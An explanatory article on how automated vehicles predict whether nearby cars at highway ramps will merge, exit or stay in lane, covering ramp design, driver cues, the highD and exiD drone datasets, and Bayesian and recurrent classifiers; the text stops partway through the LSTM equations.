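# Predicting whether vehicles will merge, exit or stay in lane at highway ramps, and what happens when the prediction is wrong

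## What is a vehicle's intent at a highway ramp?

A highway ramp is a road that vehicles use to enter or leave a highway. Where it meets the highway, some drivers speed up to merge and others slow down to exit, all within a few hundred metres, while most stay in their lane. An automated vehicle has to estimate which of these each nearby car will do, because its own safe speed and position depend on what the other cars do. Engineers use *intent* to mean the manoeuvre a driver will carry out within a stated time, and they call the automated vehicle doing the estimating the *ego vehicle*.

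How hard the estimate is, and even what there is to estimate, depends on the layout of the road.

### Ramp layouts and the question each one poses

An entering vehicle first reaches an acceleration lane beside the highway, where it gains speed and its driver looks for a gap. *15.7 Ramps & Direct Connectors*, a chapter of the Texas transportation department's design manual, describes two forms. A parallel-type entrance has a full extra lane that runs alongside the highway and then narrows to nothing over a taper of at least 300 feet (about 90 m). In a taper-type entrance, the ramp joins the highway directly at a shallow angle, moving one foot sideways for every 50 to 70 feet forward. In both forms, the driver should be close to highway speed when merging.

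Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) mapped four German highway entrances in *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map*. The entrance lanes measured 160 to 220 m from where the solid line becomes dashed to where the lane ends. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in only six to eight seconds.

A car on a lane that ends will almost certainly merge, so what remains to predict is when it will merge and into which gap. Li and colleagues found cars merging at every point along the lane, while trucks and vans mostly merged in its middle and rear parts. At one site, where 1,392 vehicles merged, 96 cars crossed the solid line before reaching the dashed section. According to the literature review in the National Academies' *Design Guidance for Freeway Mainline Ramp Terminals* (2012), drivers tend to use the whole of a well-designed acceleration lane, but on an inadequate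 one they merge more aggressively and leave part of it unused because they fear getting trapped at the end.

Exits also come in two forms. At a parallel-type exit, a deceleration lane opens beside the highway. At a taper-type exit, the outer edge of the road angles away, usually by 2 to 5 degrees. Further on, the ramp and the highway divide at the gore. The gore's *painted nose* is the point where the edges of the two roadways meet, and it is the last place a driver can legally choose between them. Its *physical nose*, a little downstream, is where something with actual width separates the roadways.

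A car in the right-hand lane half a kilometre before an exit may leave or go on, depending on the driver's route, which an outside observer cannot see. Many exiting drivers reveal their intent by braking while still in the through lane, but others have not yet decided. *Chapter 8. Interchanges*, from the US Federal Highway Administration's guidance on road design for aging drivers, describes a 1973 study by Taylor and McGee of erratic manoeuvres at exits, such as swerving, stopping in the gore or cutting across its markings. Of the drivers who made these manoeuvres, 77% did not know the route well, and more than half of those who took the exit were not properly prepared for it. Such drivers may have no settled intent to detect until the last second or two.

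The auxiliary lane combines the two situations. Where an exit closely follows an entrance, designers join the entrance's acceleration lane to the exit's deceleration lane. In Texas they do so when the painted noses are less than 2,000 feet (610 m) apart. Entering vehicles then move left across the path of vehicles moving right to leave, which traffic engineers call weaving. An entering driver doesn't have to merge, and can instead stay in the lane and leave at the next exit. *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (2023) describes the cloverleaf, Germany's most common interchange, as a place where drivers have very little time to watch several other vehicles and the gaps between them.

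### Lane changes with and without a deadline

These differences reflect a common distinction in traffic research between discretionary and mandatory lane changes. *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset* (Wang and Gao, 2025) defines a *discretionary* lane change as one a driver makes because the other lane offers better conditions, usually more speed. A *mandatory* lane change is one a driver has to make, either to avoid an obstruction ahead or to be in the correct lane for the next manoeuvre. Merging from a lane that ends is mandatory, but moving right to exit is mandatory only for drivers whose route takes that exit.

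Merging from an acceleration lane differs in practice from overtaking because it has a deadline. A driver who wants to overtake can give up if the gap closes, but a merging driver has to try the next gap before the lane runs out. The deadline makes it more certain that the driver will merge, but the exact timing is harder to predict because it depends on what neighbouring drivers do within a short stretch of road.

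### The ego vehicle's two positions

The ego vehicle may be on the highway or entering it. Suppose first that it is on the highway, in the lane next to the entrance, with a car slightly ahead on the acceleration lane. It needs to predict whether that car will merge ahead of it or behind it, and how soon.

When the ego vehicle is on the ramp and has to merge, the driver who matters most is in the *lag vehicle*, the vehicle in the target lane that will be directly behind after the merge. That driver may well have no plan to change lanes. The ego vehicle has to predict whether the lag driver will yield, by holding back or slowing, or will close the gap. Highway traffic generally has priority, so the ego vehicle cannot assume that the lag driver will yield.

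The order of two vehicles can change during the merge. Li and colleagues separated out merges in which a highway vehicle started behind the merging vehicle, drew level, and ended up in front. The highway driver may have been faster, or the merging driver may have slowed to let the other pass. These cases made up less than 6% of merges, but the merging vehicles needed more time and more of the lane, and the risk was often high. A correct forecast of the lane change would be of little use in these cases if it didn't also predict which vehicle would end up in front.

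### From perception to planner

An automated vehicle typically handles all this in stages. Its perception system uses cameras, radar or laser scanners to measure the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles. A *motion forecaster* uses the last few seconds of measurements to predict where each vehicle will go. The *planner* then uses these forecasts to choose the ego vehicle's path and speed.

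A forecast's *prediction horizon* is how many seconds ahead it predicts. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, test horizons from one to six seconds, a typical range. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels 83 m during a three-second horizon. The time needed to compute a forecast reduces how far ahead it is useful. Abouras and Elias (2026), in *From Observation to Prediction*, needed about one second to run their model, and they concede that this makes its one-second forecasts obsolete.

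A forecaster can make two kinds of error about a merge. In a *missed merge*, it predicts that a vehicle will stay in its lane, but the vehicle merges. Meanwhile, the planner has kept its speed and driven towards the space the vehicle is about to enter. In a *false merge alarm*, the forecaster predicts a merge that does not happen, and the planner may brake unnecessarily with traffic close behind. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists unsafe braking, uncomfortable control and too little time for a cooperative response among the possible results of late or incorrect anticipation.

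Both errors depend on the prediction horizon. If the forecaster predicts a merge within three seconds and the car merges after five, that counts as a false merge alarm. On a lane that ends, most false alarms should be of this kind, where the forecaster gets the manoeuvre right but the timing wrong. At an exit, a false alarm means that the car ahead stays in lane after the forecaster predicted it would leave, so the plan relies on road space that does not become free.

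Many forecasters give a probability rather than a yes or no, and these probabilities can be systematically off even when no single forecast is plainly wrong. If cars given a 10% chance of merging in fact merge 30% of the time, the planner will leave too little room. Kılınç and colleagues warn that such errors can pass into the planning stage and change how cautiously the vehicle responds.

### Intent as a label

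Nobody observes the intent that a forecast is judged against. A lane change truly begins with the driver's decision, which *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) calls "impossible to measure". Researchers instead infer intent from recordings of what the vehicle did.

Kılınç and colleagues give an exact version. At each moment *t* the intent *I* takes one of three values. It is L if the vehicle changes lane to the left between *t* and *t + h*, where *h* is the horizon, R if it changes to the right, and K (for "keep") if it does neither. The forecaster's task is to estimate the probability of each value from everything observed up to *t*:

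P(*Iₜ* = L | *O₁*, …, *Oₜ*), and likewise for R and K,

where *O₁* to *Oₜ* are the successive observations of the vehicle and its neighbours.

This definition is clear, but it describes the vehicle's future motion, which can differ from what the driver intends. Suppose a driver on an acceleration lane will cross into the highway in five seconds. The label is L with a six-second horizon but K with a three-second horizon, the same label as for a driver who means to stay in the lane until the next exit. A driver who wants to merge but finds every gap closed also counts as keeping the lane for as long as the blockage lasts.

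Researchers must also choose when a lane change begins. *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* (2019) notes that human annotators disagree on the moment. For one of its datasets, it used an automatic rule that set the label three seconds before the vehicle's lane assignment changed. In *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), Shi, Wang and colleagues mark the start when the vehicle is at least 0.2 m off the centre of its lane and then drifts steadily sideways in one direction for at least half a second. Manzour and colleagues count back from the moment the vehicle crosses the lane marking.

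These rules give quite different meanings to "early". Suppose, for illustration, that a car in a lane 3.66 m (12 feet) wide drifts left from the centre at a steady 0.5 m/s. The middle of the car reaches the line after moving 1.83 m, so the 0.2 m start comes about 3.3 seconds before the crossing. A forecast made three seconds before that start is 6.3 seconds ahead of the crossing. If the car drifts twice as fast, the start comes only 1.6 seconds before the crossing, and the same three-second forecast is 4.6 seconds ahead. Manzour and colleagues report some anticipation seven to eight seconds before the crossing. To compare that figure with a three-second horizon from another paper, a reader needs to know which event each paper measures from.

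Ramps make it harder to say when a lane change starts and ends. *Modeling mandatory and discretionary lane changes using dynamic interaction networks* (2022) found that mandatory changes took longer in its data because the vehicles stayed very close to the lane marking for a long time before crossing it. Such a vehicle is well over 0.2 m off centre but is not drifting steadily, so it is unclear whether its lane change has begun. Li and colleagues counted three starting points and four end points in earlier work on merging, from first entering the ramp to driving steadily on the highway, which gives at least twelve possible definitions of one merge. For their own measurements, they chose two events that can be identified using a map: the vehicle passing the start of the dashed line, and its centre crossing into the highway lane.

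### The two German drone datasets

Much of the evidence on ramp prediction comes from two collections of drone video. For *The highD Dataset* (2018), Krajewski, Bock and colleagues flew a camera drone beside German highways around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. They filmed six straight sites for a total of 16.5 hours and extracted the paths of about 110,000 vehicles. The companion dataset, exiD, covers entrances and exits, with 69,172 vehicles recorded over a little more than 16 hours at seven sites, one of them a weaving area. Four of the seven sites have no speed limit, according to *exiD (LevelX)*, a guide to the data from the software project Tactics2D.

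A drone films from above, so no vehicle hides another, and the measured paths are far more complete than those an automated vehicle's own sensors record in dense traffic. This completeness helps researchers, but it is also a reason for caution about their results. The drone also covers only a short stretch of road, about 420 m at each highD site, and *DRIFT open dataset* (2025) lists the same length for the exiD sites. The median vehicle in highD is in view for 13.6 seconds, so the recording misses a driver's move to the right-hand lane two kilometres before an exit. Krajewski and colleagues filmed only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so highD has no data on rain or darkness.

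Researchers often use highD as the straight-road baseline and exiD as the ramp case, and forecasters do worse on exiD. But highD may also include ramp traffic. Wang and Gao examined 10,127 lane changes at the most heavily recorded highD site. In one direction of travel, drivers gained speed on average after changing lanes, as expected of discretionary changes. In the other direction they lost speed, but the loss disappeared when Wang and Gao excluded changes towards a suspected exit. They infer that there is probably an exit just outside the recorded area, and that some of the lane changes are mandatory ones by drivers heading for it.

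## Which cues show whether a vehicle will enter, exit or stay?

A vehicle's position, movement, lights and available room are evidence of whether it will enter, exit or stay in its lane. The table lists the main cues at a ramp.

| Cue | What it suggests | When it appears | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the end of the lane | How soon a merge must come | As soon as the vehicle is on the lane | It does not show which gap the driver will take |
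| Lane and distance to the exit | Whether the driver is preparing to leave | A kilometre or more before the exit | Some exiting drivers overtake first or move over late |
| Sideways offset, sideways speed and heading | A lane change has begun | About 1.5 to 3 seconds before the crossing | Vehicles wander in their lanes, and contested merges stall |
| Speeding up or braking | Fitting into a gap, yielding or leaving | Often before any sideways movement | The same braking fits all three purposes |
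| Indicator | A wish to change lanes | Before the movement in many cases | Many drivers signal late or never |
| Gaps to surrounding vehicles | Whether a merge is possible now | Once both neighbours are in view | Drivers force their way into small gaps |

### Where vehicles merge

On a lane that ends, a vehicle's position mostly helps to predict when it will merge. *Extraction and Analysis of Highway On-Ramp Merging Scenarios from Naturalistic Trajectory Data* (2021) measured where merges began and finished along the acceleration lane. Half had begun by 27% of the lane's length, and about 80% by the midpoint. Only 39% had finished by the midpoint, and 7.3% were still under way after the lane ended.

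The merges' starting points fell into two clusters, one early in the lane and one late. About 20% of the merges had not begun by the midpoint, and about two-thirds of those began in the last quarter of the lane or later. A car that passes the midpoint without moving over will therefore probably wait until near the end.

In *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging*, Liu, Jahedinia and colleagues (2024) describe aggressive, moderate and conservative merging preferences among drivers in the exiD recordings. Aggressive drivers merge near the start of the lane, moderate drivers watch the traffic and merge around the middle, and conservative drivers let highway vehicles pass and merge near the end.

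Traffic could produce much of the same pattern even if drivers did not differ in temperament. In their map-based analysis of four exiD entrances, Li and colleagues sorted merges by which highway vehicles were within 100 m. The table shows the range of the four sites' averages for cars, with distance and time measured from the start of the dashed line.

| Highway vehicles within 100 m | Share of the lane used | Time taken |
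|---|---|---|
| None ahead or behind | 26–39% | 1.9–4.1 s |
| One ahead only | 24–41% | 1.7–4.2 s |
| One behind only | 37–49% | 2.5–5.0 s |
| One ahead and one behind | 33–50% | 2.4–5.0 s |
| One that started behind and ended up ahead | 46–66% | 4.0–8.4 s |

Vehicles tend to merge later when a highway vehicle is close behind, and later still when one draws level and passes them. Merge timing differs almost as much between sites as between traffic situations, and Li and colleagues conclude that pooling data from the sites is unreliable. All but one of the cars that merged too early, by crossing the solid line, did so at two of the four sites. A model trained on one ramp may therefore misjudge when vehicles will merge at another.

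Trucks mostly merge in the middle and rear of the lane, and they take longer to merge than cars. At the site with the longest lane, trucks with no highway vehicle nearby used half the lane on average and took 5.7 seconds, while cars used 26% and took 2.4 seconds. That group included only 17 trucks, but the result fits the overall pattern. It is normal for a truck to be halfway along the lane without having moved sideways, so this should not lower the estimate that it will merge.

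### Approaching an exit

Exiting drivers often show their plan by moving toward the exit side well before the ramp. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Behavior in Freeway Off-Ramp Areas*, studied 433 lane changes by exiting drivers around Shanghai. The data came from a study of 60 drivers who used instrumented cars for their everyday trips, and the sample covered straight stretches with four lanes in each direction. Most changes into the lane nearest the exit began between 1,200 m and 290 m before the ramp, although a diagram in the paper puts the nearer limit at 240 m. Most changes out of the lane farthest from the exit began between 2,300 m and 470 m before the ramp.

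A driver who moves away from the exit may still take it. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 319 of the lane changes, all made from the two middle lanes, where drivers could move left or right. A heavy vehicle ahead in the lane to the right multiplied the odds of moving left by about six, about the same effect as being 600 m farther from the exit. These drivers were going to exit but preferred to avoid or overtake a truck first. An observer who saw only the move left would probably have expected them to stay on the highway.

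Drivers also move over for an exit later in dense traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers moved right early when the road was clear, but in heavier traffic they stayed in the faster lanes, or even moved left, and crossed over only as they neared the ramp. They describe queue-jumping at the exit as frequent. A vehicle that exits late cuts in from the left of an ego vehicle in the right-hand lane with little warning, after its lane position suggested it would stay on the highway.

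### Movement within the lane

Sideways motion is the most direct sign that a lane change has begun. *The PREVENTION Challenge* (2020), a test of how well people predict lane changes, lists drifting within the lane and slightly turned front wheels among the subtle signs an attentive driver can watch for.

Cars also drift sideways when they are staying in their lane. In *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024) examined how cars on highways around Gothenburg, Sweden, moved when no other vehicle influenced them. For 90% of the time, the cars stayed within about 0.4 m of the lane's centre and drifted sideways at no more than 0.17 m/s. The researchers also looked for a sideways speed that would mark the start of a lane change. With thresholds of 0.20 m/s and above, some vehicles had already crossed the lane line before they reached the threshold.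 The researchers therefore chose 0.15 m/s, which is within the range of normal drift. Any such threshold produces either false alarms or late detections.

Sideways drift gives little warning before a car crosses the lane line. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.66 m lane, has 0.93 m between its side and the line. If it drifts at 0.5 m/s, its side reaches the line in 1.9 seconds. A forecaster that waited until the car was 0.4 m off centre, to rule out normal wandering within the lane, would have 1.1 seconds left.

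Heading adds little at highway speed. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s turns the car's direction of travel by just over one degree. In a queue moving at 5 m/s, the same sideways speed turns it by nearly six degrees, so the angle is much easier to see.

Sideways speed is also a poor guide to how much surrounding traffic affects a merge. Li and colleagues found that cars moved sideways faster than trucks and vans, but peak sideways speed varied much less between traffic situations than the time and distance needed to merge.

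Changes in forward speed can come earlier, but they are harder to interpret. Most drivers speed up on an acceleration lane whichever gap they have chosen. A car that slows on an auxiliary lane may be heading for the next exit or letting a highway vehicle pass before merging behind it.

### Indicators and brake lights

An indicator is the only cue on this list that a driver gives on purpose, and it can come before any movement. Jokhio and colleagues analysed 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers in Gothenburg. Drivers signalled before starting the lane change in 60% of them, after starting it in 33%, and not at all in 7%. Eleven professional test drivers made nearly 40% of these lane changes, so the sample is not typical of everyday traffic.

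Most of the earlier studies that Jokhio and colleagues review found less signalling. On a Virginia interstate, 16 drivers with no observer in the car signalled in 44% of lane changes. An Ohio study reported 92%, but an observer sat beside the driver. In a Chinese study, drivers signalled about 40% of the time without instructions, and only about 65% when told to signal before every lane change. According to Jokhio and colleagues, Lin and Bao's *The Effect of Turn Signal Onset on Lateral Performance Measures* found a signal in about 70% of lane changes in a large US field test of instrumented cars, but half of those signals came after the car had started changing lanes.

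These rates describe lane changes in general, and merging drivers may signal more or less often. The Gothenburg data give some reason to expect more signalling when there is a vehicle behind in the target lane. In those cases, the odds of not signalling at all, rather than signalling beforehand, were about two-thirds lower. Drivers signal less often in emergencies. A report for the US road-safety agency NHTSA examined 135 lane-change events, three of them crashes and the rest near-crashes. Drivers had signalled in 85% of planned moves to the left but in only 24% of unplanned ones, which Jokhio and colleagues describe as moves to avoid a crash ahead.

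An unlit indicator is therefore weak evidence that a car will stay in its lane. Suppose 100 cars are on an auxiliary lane, of which 50 are about to merge and 50 will stay in the lane until the exit. If 60% of the merging drivers signal first and none of the others do, 30 cars show an indicator, and all of them merge. Of the 70 that show none, 20 also merge, so the missing signal lowers the chance of a merge only from 50% to 29%. A lit indicator shows that the driver wants to move over but gives little idea of when, since a driver can leave it on for the length of the ramp while waiting for a gap.

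Brake lights are less informative. In the through lane just before an exit, they may mean that the driver is leaving, but drivers also brake when traffic ahead slows or to make room for another vehicle. Drivers can also slow gently by lifting off the accelerator, which may not turn on the brake lights.

### Which gaps drivers accept

The surrounding gaps help show whether a driver who wants to merge can do so now. The *lead gap* is the clear distance between the merging vehicle and the one ahead in the target lane, and the *lag gap* is the distance to the one behind. *Gap acceptance* theory assumes that each driver has a critical gap, the smallest they will accept, and merges when the available gaps are larger.

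Suppose two cars on a highway are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 50 m apart, and a 5 m long car is alongside the space between them, doing 25 m/s on the acceleration lane. If it merged now, it would be 20 m behind the car in front (the lead gap) and 25 m ahead of the car behind (the lag gap). At their current speeds, the merging car would cover the lead gap in 0.8 seconds, and the car behind would cover the lag gap in 0.83 seconds. A driver who accepts gaps of 0.7 seconds would merge, but one who requires a full second would not.

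The two gaps are similar in size, but the lag gap is more dangerous. The lead gap is growing because the car ahead is faster, while the lag gap is shrinking by 5 m every second. The lag gap's *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed, is 5 seconds. If the merging driver accelerates at 1 m/s², matching the highway speed also takes 5 seconds, and the lag gap shrinks to 12.5 m unless the lag driver slows down. If the merging driver accelerated to 30 m/s before crossing, the lag gap would still be 12.5 m but would no longer be shrinking. This would use about 138 m of road, most of the shortest entrance lane that Li and colleagues mapped. A forecaster therefore needs both speeds and the remaining length of lane as well as the gap in metres.

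Human drivers accept a wide range of gaps. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which 95% of drivers changed lanes only when they had more than 15 m behind them and were going faster than the following vehicle. Liu and colleagues require a gap of 1.8 seconds for their merging controller, which is 54 m at 30 m/s. An ego vehicle that expected human drivers to wait for a gap that large would fail to predict many merges.

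The size of the gap may be a poor guide to what a truck will do. *Gap Acceptance During Lane Changes by Large-Truck Drivers* (2017) found no linear relation between closing speed and the truck's distance from the other vehicle in lane changes to the left. In changes to the right, the distances clustered at short range.

Gap acceptance works worst in congestion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* that drivers there begin to merge even when the gap is below the critical value, because they must get in before the lane ends and expect the gap to open as they move across. In the congested merges they recorded, drivers ended up only about 5 to 7 m from neighbouring vehicles. The gap at the start of such a merge is a weak predictor of whether it will happen, and the response of the driver behind matters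 more.

### How lag drivers respond

A lag driver can make room by moving into the next lane or by slowing down. In *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) counted how often lag drivers change lanes. They surveyed more than 50,000 US on-ramps, picked eight that covered most of the range in speed, slope and lane length, and recorded traffic there with roadside laser scanners to create the HOMER dataset. From HOMER and exiD, they selected lag vehicles that had a passing lane beside them and stayed within 60 m of a merging vehicle for more than five seconds.

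In the US data, 3,331 lag vehicles (97.7%) kept their lane and 80 (2.3%) changed lanes. In exiD, 647 (92.2%) kept their lane and 55 (7.8%) changed. Holley and colleagues inferred that the drivers who changed lanes were reacting to the merging vehicle, but some may have wanted to overtake anyway, so the share who moved over to make room could be lower.

A driver who keeps their lane may or may not yield. The 97.7% includes drivers who slowed down, held their speed or closed the gap, and Holley and colleagues did not count these groups separately. Their lateral position looks the same in all three cases, so an ego vehicle that wants to merge has to judge yielding mostly from the lag vehicle's speed.

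That cue develops slowly. If a lag driver slows at 0.5 m/s², after one second the car is only 0.5 m/s slower and the gap is 0.25 m longer than it would otherwise have been. After three seconds the car is 1.5 m/s slower and the gap is 2.25 m longer. In those three seconds, an ego vehicle travelling at 90 km/h uses up 75 m of its lane.

The rare lane changes are also hard to predict from the traffic situation. Holley and colleagues tuned two decision models that use speeds, gaps and the braking needed to avoid a crash. With a single setting for all drivers, one model correctly predicted 92% of lane-keeping cases but only 20% of lane changes, while the other correctly predicted 66% and 80%. They suggest that important factors may be missing or that drivers in similar situations decide differently, in which case a forecaster may have to wait for the first sideways movement.

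### Contested and aborted merges

In most of the lane changes that Zhang and colleagues studied, the following vehicle in the target lane was hardly affected, and the time gap to it did not help predict which way a driver would move. Drawing on earlier research, they also state that a lane change in dense traffic needs the cooperation of at least one following driver in the target lane, but they did not test this with their own data.

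Wang and colleagues studied cooperation directly, using 1,077 merges from drone video of a congested on-ramp in China in the public INTERACTION dataset. They called a merge "rude" if a highway vehicle behind the merging car got ahead of it between the moment the car's left front wheel touched the lane line and the moment its centre crossed. By this definition, 288 merges (27%) were rude. They called the other 789 "courteous", but that label only means that nobody overtook, and some of the highway drivers behind may never have had a chance to.

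In the rude merges, the highway driver held a nearly constant speed, and the merging car slowed its forward and sideways movement until it was almost beside the highway vehicle. Some merging cars came close to a standstill, running parallel to the line. Once the highway vehicle had passed, the merging driver accelerated and moved in behind it, while the next highway driver slowed to leave room. Merging cars travelled 27.5 m on average between first touching the line and crossing it, compared with 18.4 m in the courteous merges. Rude merges also happened more often near the end of the ramp.

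Each rude merge includes an aborted one, since the driver gave up one gap and took the next. Partway through, the car's sideways speed drops, and the driver looks as though they have decided not to merge. A forecaster that then switched to "staying in lane" would be wrong within seconds. The highway vehicle's failure to slow down is an earlier sign of trouble, but a forecaster can easily miss it because the vehicle's speed doesn't change.

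Wang and colleagues also tested which measurements were related to how much of the ramp remained. Relative speed was related to it in both rude and courteous merges, but relative distance only in courteous ones. They conclude that drivers use different information in the two cases, but the test shows only a statistical association, not what the drivers were looking at. The sample also includes only vehicles that eventually crossed the line, so it omits drivers who gave up, such as those on an auxiliary lane who abandon a merge and take the next exit.

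### What a car's own sensors miss

Almost all the measurements of merging above come from drones or roadside scanners. Holley and colleagues note that these lose sight of fewer vehicles than a moving car's sensors do. At a ramp, a truck in the right-hand lane can hide the lag vehicle from a merging car, or hide the entire acceleration lane from a car farther left. A car that can't detect the lag vehicle can't measure the lag gap or tell whether that vehicle is yielding. The ego vehicle may also miss a slow car farther along the acceleration lane that is causing the driver behind it to move over early.

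Liu and colleagues note that ramps often approach the highway at a distance, with trees or advertising signs in between, so a merging car's radar detects highway traffic only from a certain point onwards. A drone records the highway vehicles' speeds throughout, but the car can only start estimating them when the vehicles come into view.

The INTERACTION tracks, which come from drone recordings, give each vehicle's position, speed, heading and size, but don't record its lights. A model trained only on such tracks cannot learn from indicators, although drivers in Gothenburg switched theirs on before moving in three out of five lane changes.

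## How does a classifier turn those cues into a predicted manoeuvre?

A manoeuvre classifier takes measurements of a vehicle and its neighbours and outputs the probabilities that the vehicle will move left, move right or keep its lane. The three probabilities add up to 100%. The simplest classifiers combine a few cues using an explicit rule, while later ones learn how to combine them from thousands of recorded lane changes.

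### Combining cues with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule starts from a *prior*, the probability of a merge before any cue comes in. Each cue then multiplies the odds of a merge by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the cue appears before a merge than otherwise.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 200 of 1,000 cars on an auxiliary lane will merge within three seconds, so the prior is 20%. If 60% of the merging cars and 10% of the others have an indicator on, a merging car is six times as likely to be signalling. That makes 120 merging cars and 80 others, so a car with its indicator on has a 120/200, or 60%, probability of merging. Suppose also that 40% of merging cars and 10% of the others drift towards the highway, whether or not they signal, a ratio of four. Of the 120 merging cars, 48 drift, and of the 80 others, 8 do. A car that signals and drifts therefore has a 48/56,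 or 86%, probability of merging. In odds, the calculation is 0.25 × 6 × 4 = 6, or six to one.

The 80 signalling cars that don't merge in time are probably more likely to drift than other non-merging cars, but the second step assumes they aren't. Many of their drivers want to merge but will take four or five seconds to cross the line, so they both signal and edge sideways. If 20 of the 80 drift instead of 8, the true probability is 48/68, or 71%, but the rule still gives 86%. It overestimates because it treats the two cues as separate evidence, when both partly reflect the same wish to merge.

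Using two measurements of the same movement makes this worse. If a classifier multiplies the odds by four for sideways speed and by four again for heading, the probability reaches 96%, although the second measurement adds almost no information. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) explains that the *naive Bayes* classifier treats all cues as independent within each class, so an exact copy of a feature doubles that feature's influence. The paper proposes leaving out features that are highly correlated with others. It also notes that naive Bayes often picks the right class anyway, but a planner may also require an accurate probability, to distinguish a 71% chance of a merge from a 96% chance.

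### Tracking a belief over time

Many early lane-change classifiers were *support vector machines*, which learn the boundary that separates examples of different manoeuvres by the widest margin. A basic version classifies each moment separately, so its prediction can switch back and forth. Kılınç and colleagues cite a 2013 system by Kumar and others that passed the classifier's outputs through a Bayesian filter to steady them.

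A *hidden Markov model* builds in this continuity by treating intent as a hidden state that usually persists from one moment to the next and makes some measurements more likely than others. *Driving Intention Recognition Model for Highway Ramp-Merging Scene* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied one to merging traffic on Interstate 80 in NGSIM, a public set of US vehicle tracks. The model predicted whether highway vehicles in conflict with a merging car would change lanes to avoid it or stay in their lane. It was right more than 95% of the time, more often than a support vector machine or a neural network. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the vehicles changed lanes, since almost 98% of the lag drivers in Holley and colleagues' US data stayed in their lane.

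Kılınç and colleagues developed the idea further in August 2026. Their *recursive Bayesian filter* holds a belief, meaning one probability each for keep (K), left (L) and right (R), and updates it 25 times a second:

P(*Iₜ* | *O₁*, …, *Oₜ*) = (1/*Z*) × P(*Oₜ* | *Iₜ*) × Σ P(*Iₜ* | *Iₜ₋₁*) × P(*Iₜ₋₁* | *O₁*, …, *Oₜ₋₁*)

The sum runs over the three possible previous intents. It adjusts the previous belief for the small chance that the intent has changed, a chance the researchers estimate from the recordings. The term P(*Oₜ* | *Iₜ*) is how likely the new measurements are under each intent, and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

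Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 80% to keeping lane, 15% to a left change and 5% to a right change. It also assumes that, from one frame to the next, the driver's intent has a 98% chance of staying the same and a 1% chance of switching to each of the other two. The probabilities for the next frame, before any new measurement, are then 78.6%, 15.6% and 5.9%. In that frame the car drifts slightly left, a movement four times as likely if the driver intends a left change as if the driver intends to keep lane, and half as likely if the driver intends a right change as if the driver intends to keep lane. Multiplying each probability by these relative likelihoods and rescaling so that they sum to 100% raises the probability of a left change to 43%. A second frame with the same measurements raises it to 76%.

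Those two frames are only 0.04 seconds apart, so the second contains hardly any new information. The update assumes that each measurement depends only on the current intent, not on earlier measurements, so it can count the same drift as new evidence many times. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption holds only approximately. In most of their tests, the filter starts by giving each intent a probability of one third and runs over the last 0.4 seconds, or about ten frames.

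The filter uses 16 measurements: the vehicle's forward and sideways speed and acceleration, and the distance and relative speed of six neighbours, one ahead and one behind in its own lane and in each adjacent lane. Kılınç and colleagues left out vehicles directly alongside because these did not help separate the classes in highD, the straight-road dataset. At a ramp, a vehicle alongside is often what blocks a merge, so leaving these vehicles out may not work there.

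The researchers compared two ways of computing the likelihoods. The first models the measurements for each intent as a weighted sum of three bell-shaped distributions, called a *Gaussian mixture*. The second trains boosted decision trees to output the probability of each intent, then divides that probability by the intent's share of the training data to get a likelihood.

When measurements of neighbouring vehicles are missing, the Gaussian mixture can drop them and use the distribution of the rest, but the trees need a value in every slot. The missing values can be filled with the code for an empty slot, a vehicle 250 m away at the same speed, but then a hidden lag vehicle looks the same as a free gap. Repeating the last value seen worked best. With a four-second horizon, it gave a *balanced accuracy* (the share of correct answers, averaged over the three manoeuvres) of 94.5% with complete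 data and 94.1% when each neighbour was missing 80% of the time. With the empty-slot code, balanced accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.0%. The Gaussian mixture did slightly better with neighbours missing than with complete data, because it performs poorly with many measurements at once.

In these tests the filter always had data on the vehicle's own motion, the most informative input. When Kılınç and colleagues blacked that out too, the balanced accuracy of the Gaussian version fell to about 65%. Running the filter over 3.2 seconds or more brought accuracy back to about 85%, because the filter carried forward its estimate from before the blackout.

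The filter mainly makes predictions steadier. Boosted trees that used the last 0.4 seconds of measurements directly were about as accurate, but the filter's prediction changed about a third less often. The filter was also better at holding the correct prediction until the crossing, for warnings of up to about three seconds. Its accuracy was 95.2% at a four-second horizon and 89.2% at six seconds.

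Kılınç and colleagues also checked *calibration*, whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. They sorted the forecasts into ten bands by predicted probability and averaged the difference between prediction and outcome, a measure called *expected calibration error*. The tree version had an average error of 5.6 percentage points, but the error was larger when the filter gave a lane change a 20–40% chance, as changes then happened considerably more often than predicted. *Isotonic regression*, which uses separate data to learn a rising curve that converts raw probabilities to corrected ones, cut the average error to 2.2 points without reducing accuracy.

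### A recurrent network for ramps

The filter uses a fixed formula to connect one moment to the next. A *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, learns that connection from examples. It keeps a list of numbers as its memory, and at each step three *gates*, each with a value between 0 and 1, control what happens to every number in the list:

1. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old memory to keep.
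2. The input gate *i* sets how much of a candidate value *g*, computed from the new measurements, to add.
3. The output gate *o* sets how much of the memory to pass on.

The memory *c* and the output *h* are then

*cₜ* = *fₜ* × *cₜ₋₁* + *iₜ* × *gₜ*, and *hₜ* = *oₜ* × tanh(*cₜ*),

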